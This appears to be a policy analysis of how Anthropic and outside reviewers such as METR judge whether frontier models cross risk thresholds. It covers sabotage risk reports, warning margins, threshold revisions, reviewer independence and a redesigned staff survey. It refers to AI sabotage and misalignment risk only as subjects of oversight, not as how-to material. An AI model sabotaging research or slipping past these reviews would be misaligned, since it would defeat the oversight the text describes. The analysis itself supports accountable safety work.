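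Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy page that, by February 2026, it had become harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would have liked. Rather than rely on those judgments alone, it had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. People can usually agree more easily that one model is better than another than that a model has crossed a threshold, so this promise leaves Anthropic less room to interpret unclear evidence in its own favor.

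The consequences of failing to rule out danger also affect how honest people are likely to be about that failure. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause development if it reached a new level without adequate protections. The 2026 rewrite replaced much of this with public goals and risk reports. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite says some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. A milder consequence reduces the motive to deny that a model has crossed a threshold, but it also gives the public less protection if the company admits that one has.

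### Warning levels and revised thresholds

If a company sets a warning level below the real threshold, it can argue about unclear evidence while a mistake would still do little harm. The margin has to cover measurement error and the growth in ability before the next assessment. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and each may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. The next report may therefore come out up to seven months after the date the last one describes. If the speed-up grew by 0.1 a month, it could go from 1.3 to 2 in that time, so the warning level would have to be 1.3 or lower. The policy requires earlier updates for some models, which would shorten the gap.

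Anthropic's first policy included a margin of this kind. It set a sixfold "buffer" in the scale of training between a model that set off the alarm and one that would be dangerous. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, because its methods couldn't predict what a model six times larger would do. It now makes informal estimates. A precise margin can therefore give false comfort, but without a number it is hard to tell when a company has used up the margin.

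People can also dismiss a warning because, by definition, the danger has not arrived. It helps to attach a modest but automatic duty to the warning, such as more frequent tests. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that trigger less demanding measures.

A company can escape any of these rules by changing the threshold. Anthropic's old threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In its August report, Anthropic wrote that its models might give significant help to people trying to make these weapons but did not meet the new threshold. Given that finding, it would have been very hard to rule out that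 the models had crossed the old threshold.

The July change to the threshold for automated research was subtler. Suppose good ideas become scarce and progress would have slowed to half its former pace, but AI restores it to the old pace. AI has then doubled the speed of research compared with what would have happened without it. Anthropic decided that this does not count, because steady progress gives no strong reason to expect a runaway acceleration. The argument is respectable and the company made the change openly, but the change also makes the threshold harder to cross.

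A ban on revising thresholds would preserve honest mistakes. A better rule would borrow from accounting, where a company that changes its method usually has to restate earlier years so that investors can compare them. An AI company could report its results under both the old and the new wording for a year, and keep the old safeguards until an outside body accepted the change. At Anthropic, the board approves policy changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company but cannot veto the changes.

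### Who reviews the company

An outside reviewer has no product to sell but depends on the company for evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Such a reviewer can find weak arguments but not facts the report leaves out. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which could reduce its dependence on a single reviewer.

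Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both the October review and METR's review of the February survey, but it vetoed neither. If a company blocks critical reviews and the public never hears of them, the published ones will be too favourable even when each is honest. Letting reviewers disclose that a review is under way is a useful protection wherever a company keeps a veto. METR had this permission throughout its review of the February report, so a missing review would have looked suspicious.

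Redaction rights are narrower, and they do less harm if the reviewer can say how much the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In the November assessment of Anthropic's speed-up, METR was able to disclose that the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers still couldn't check that evidence, but they knew how much they were relying on METR's word.

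A company can also influence a review by responding to a draft. METR showed Anthropic its criticisms of the survey, then removed two of them from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct its own report. METR published both versions, and an appendix to the second explains what changed and why. Without such a record, readers can't tell how much a company's response has softened a review.

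It also matters who chooses and pays the reviewer. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors themselves, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, and rechecking works best when there is a right answer to check against. Many of the ordinary auditors were also probably lying rather than deceiving themselves. The experiment is still strong evidence that reviewers are more accurate when the company under review doesn't control their income.

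Anthropic still selects its own reviewers, but since April 2026 the Trust has had to approve them. The Trust can also demand a review, but had not done so, according to The Next Web's article on the August report. Otherwise, Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if the company has concluded that a model in the report crosses its threshold for automated research and the public version omits information that readers need. The main safeguard against a biased judgment therefore applies only after the company has judged against its own interest. Anthropic has invited reviews that the policy did not require, but it could stop.

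Under the same policy, reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or family, romantic or household ties to its staff, but the policy doesn't exclude friendship or a shared office. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because it is too small, too close to Anthropic and too dependent on access that the company can withdraw. METR criticised both the February and the August reports, so these ties haven't prevented criticism, but they may have softened it, which is harder to detect. Very few people understand these models well enough to review them, and many of those people know one another, so stricter rules on independence would probably mean reviewers with less expertise.

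### A better staff survey

A new version of Anthropic's survey of 16 employees could use several of these remedies. The original title included the safety level at issue, and staff read in the introduction that the survey would help rule that level in or out. METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, more detail on how long each person had used the model, and either an option below 1% or a free choice of percentage. The table combines these suggestions with the other remedies.

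| Feature | How it would work | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral title | "Survey of model capabilities", with no hint of the expected answer | Staff may guess the purpose |
| Precise probabilities | Any figure from 0% to 100%, including fractions of 1% | People are bad at judging small chances |
| Answers fixed before discussion | The survey locks each answer, and later changes appear beside it with a reason | Staff may have discussed the model already |
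| Equal follow-up | An outsider asks everyone the same questions, whatever they answered | Staff may not speak freely |
| Stated result | The company gives a reviewer its decision rule before the survey opens | The company may choose a rule that it expects to pass |

People's answers stay independent when they record them before hearing anyone else's. Jan Lorenz and three colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and found that seeing other people's estimates narrowed the range of answers without making the group more accurate. A meeting before the survey could likewise produce agreement that people mistake for evidence.

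Sample size matters even if every answer is reassuring. If 16 randomly chosen employees all give low figures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of staff who would give a high figure is still 17%. With 60 employees, it falls to 5%.

The decision rule might treat the ability as not ruled out if the average answer is above 5%, or if more than one in ten respondents answer 25% or higher. The company would then have to carry out the fuller risk assessment it would otherwise skip. Respondents shouldn't know the cut-offs, because anyone who wanted a particular outcome could adjust their answer to help reach it.

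METR doubts that staff can judge such things accurately, given how badly software developers estimated the effect of AI on their own speed. The survey could test this by including a few forecasts that the company can soon check, such as whether the model will finish a certain project by the end of the month. If the staff do badly on those, the company shouldn't use their low figures to rule anything out.

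In the earlier example, a conversation that moved five of the 16 employees from 60% to 45% made the result look unanimous. Under the new rule, the same conversation would not change the result, because the average would still be far above 5% and five people would still be above 25%.
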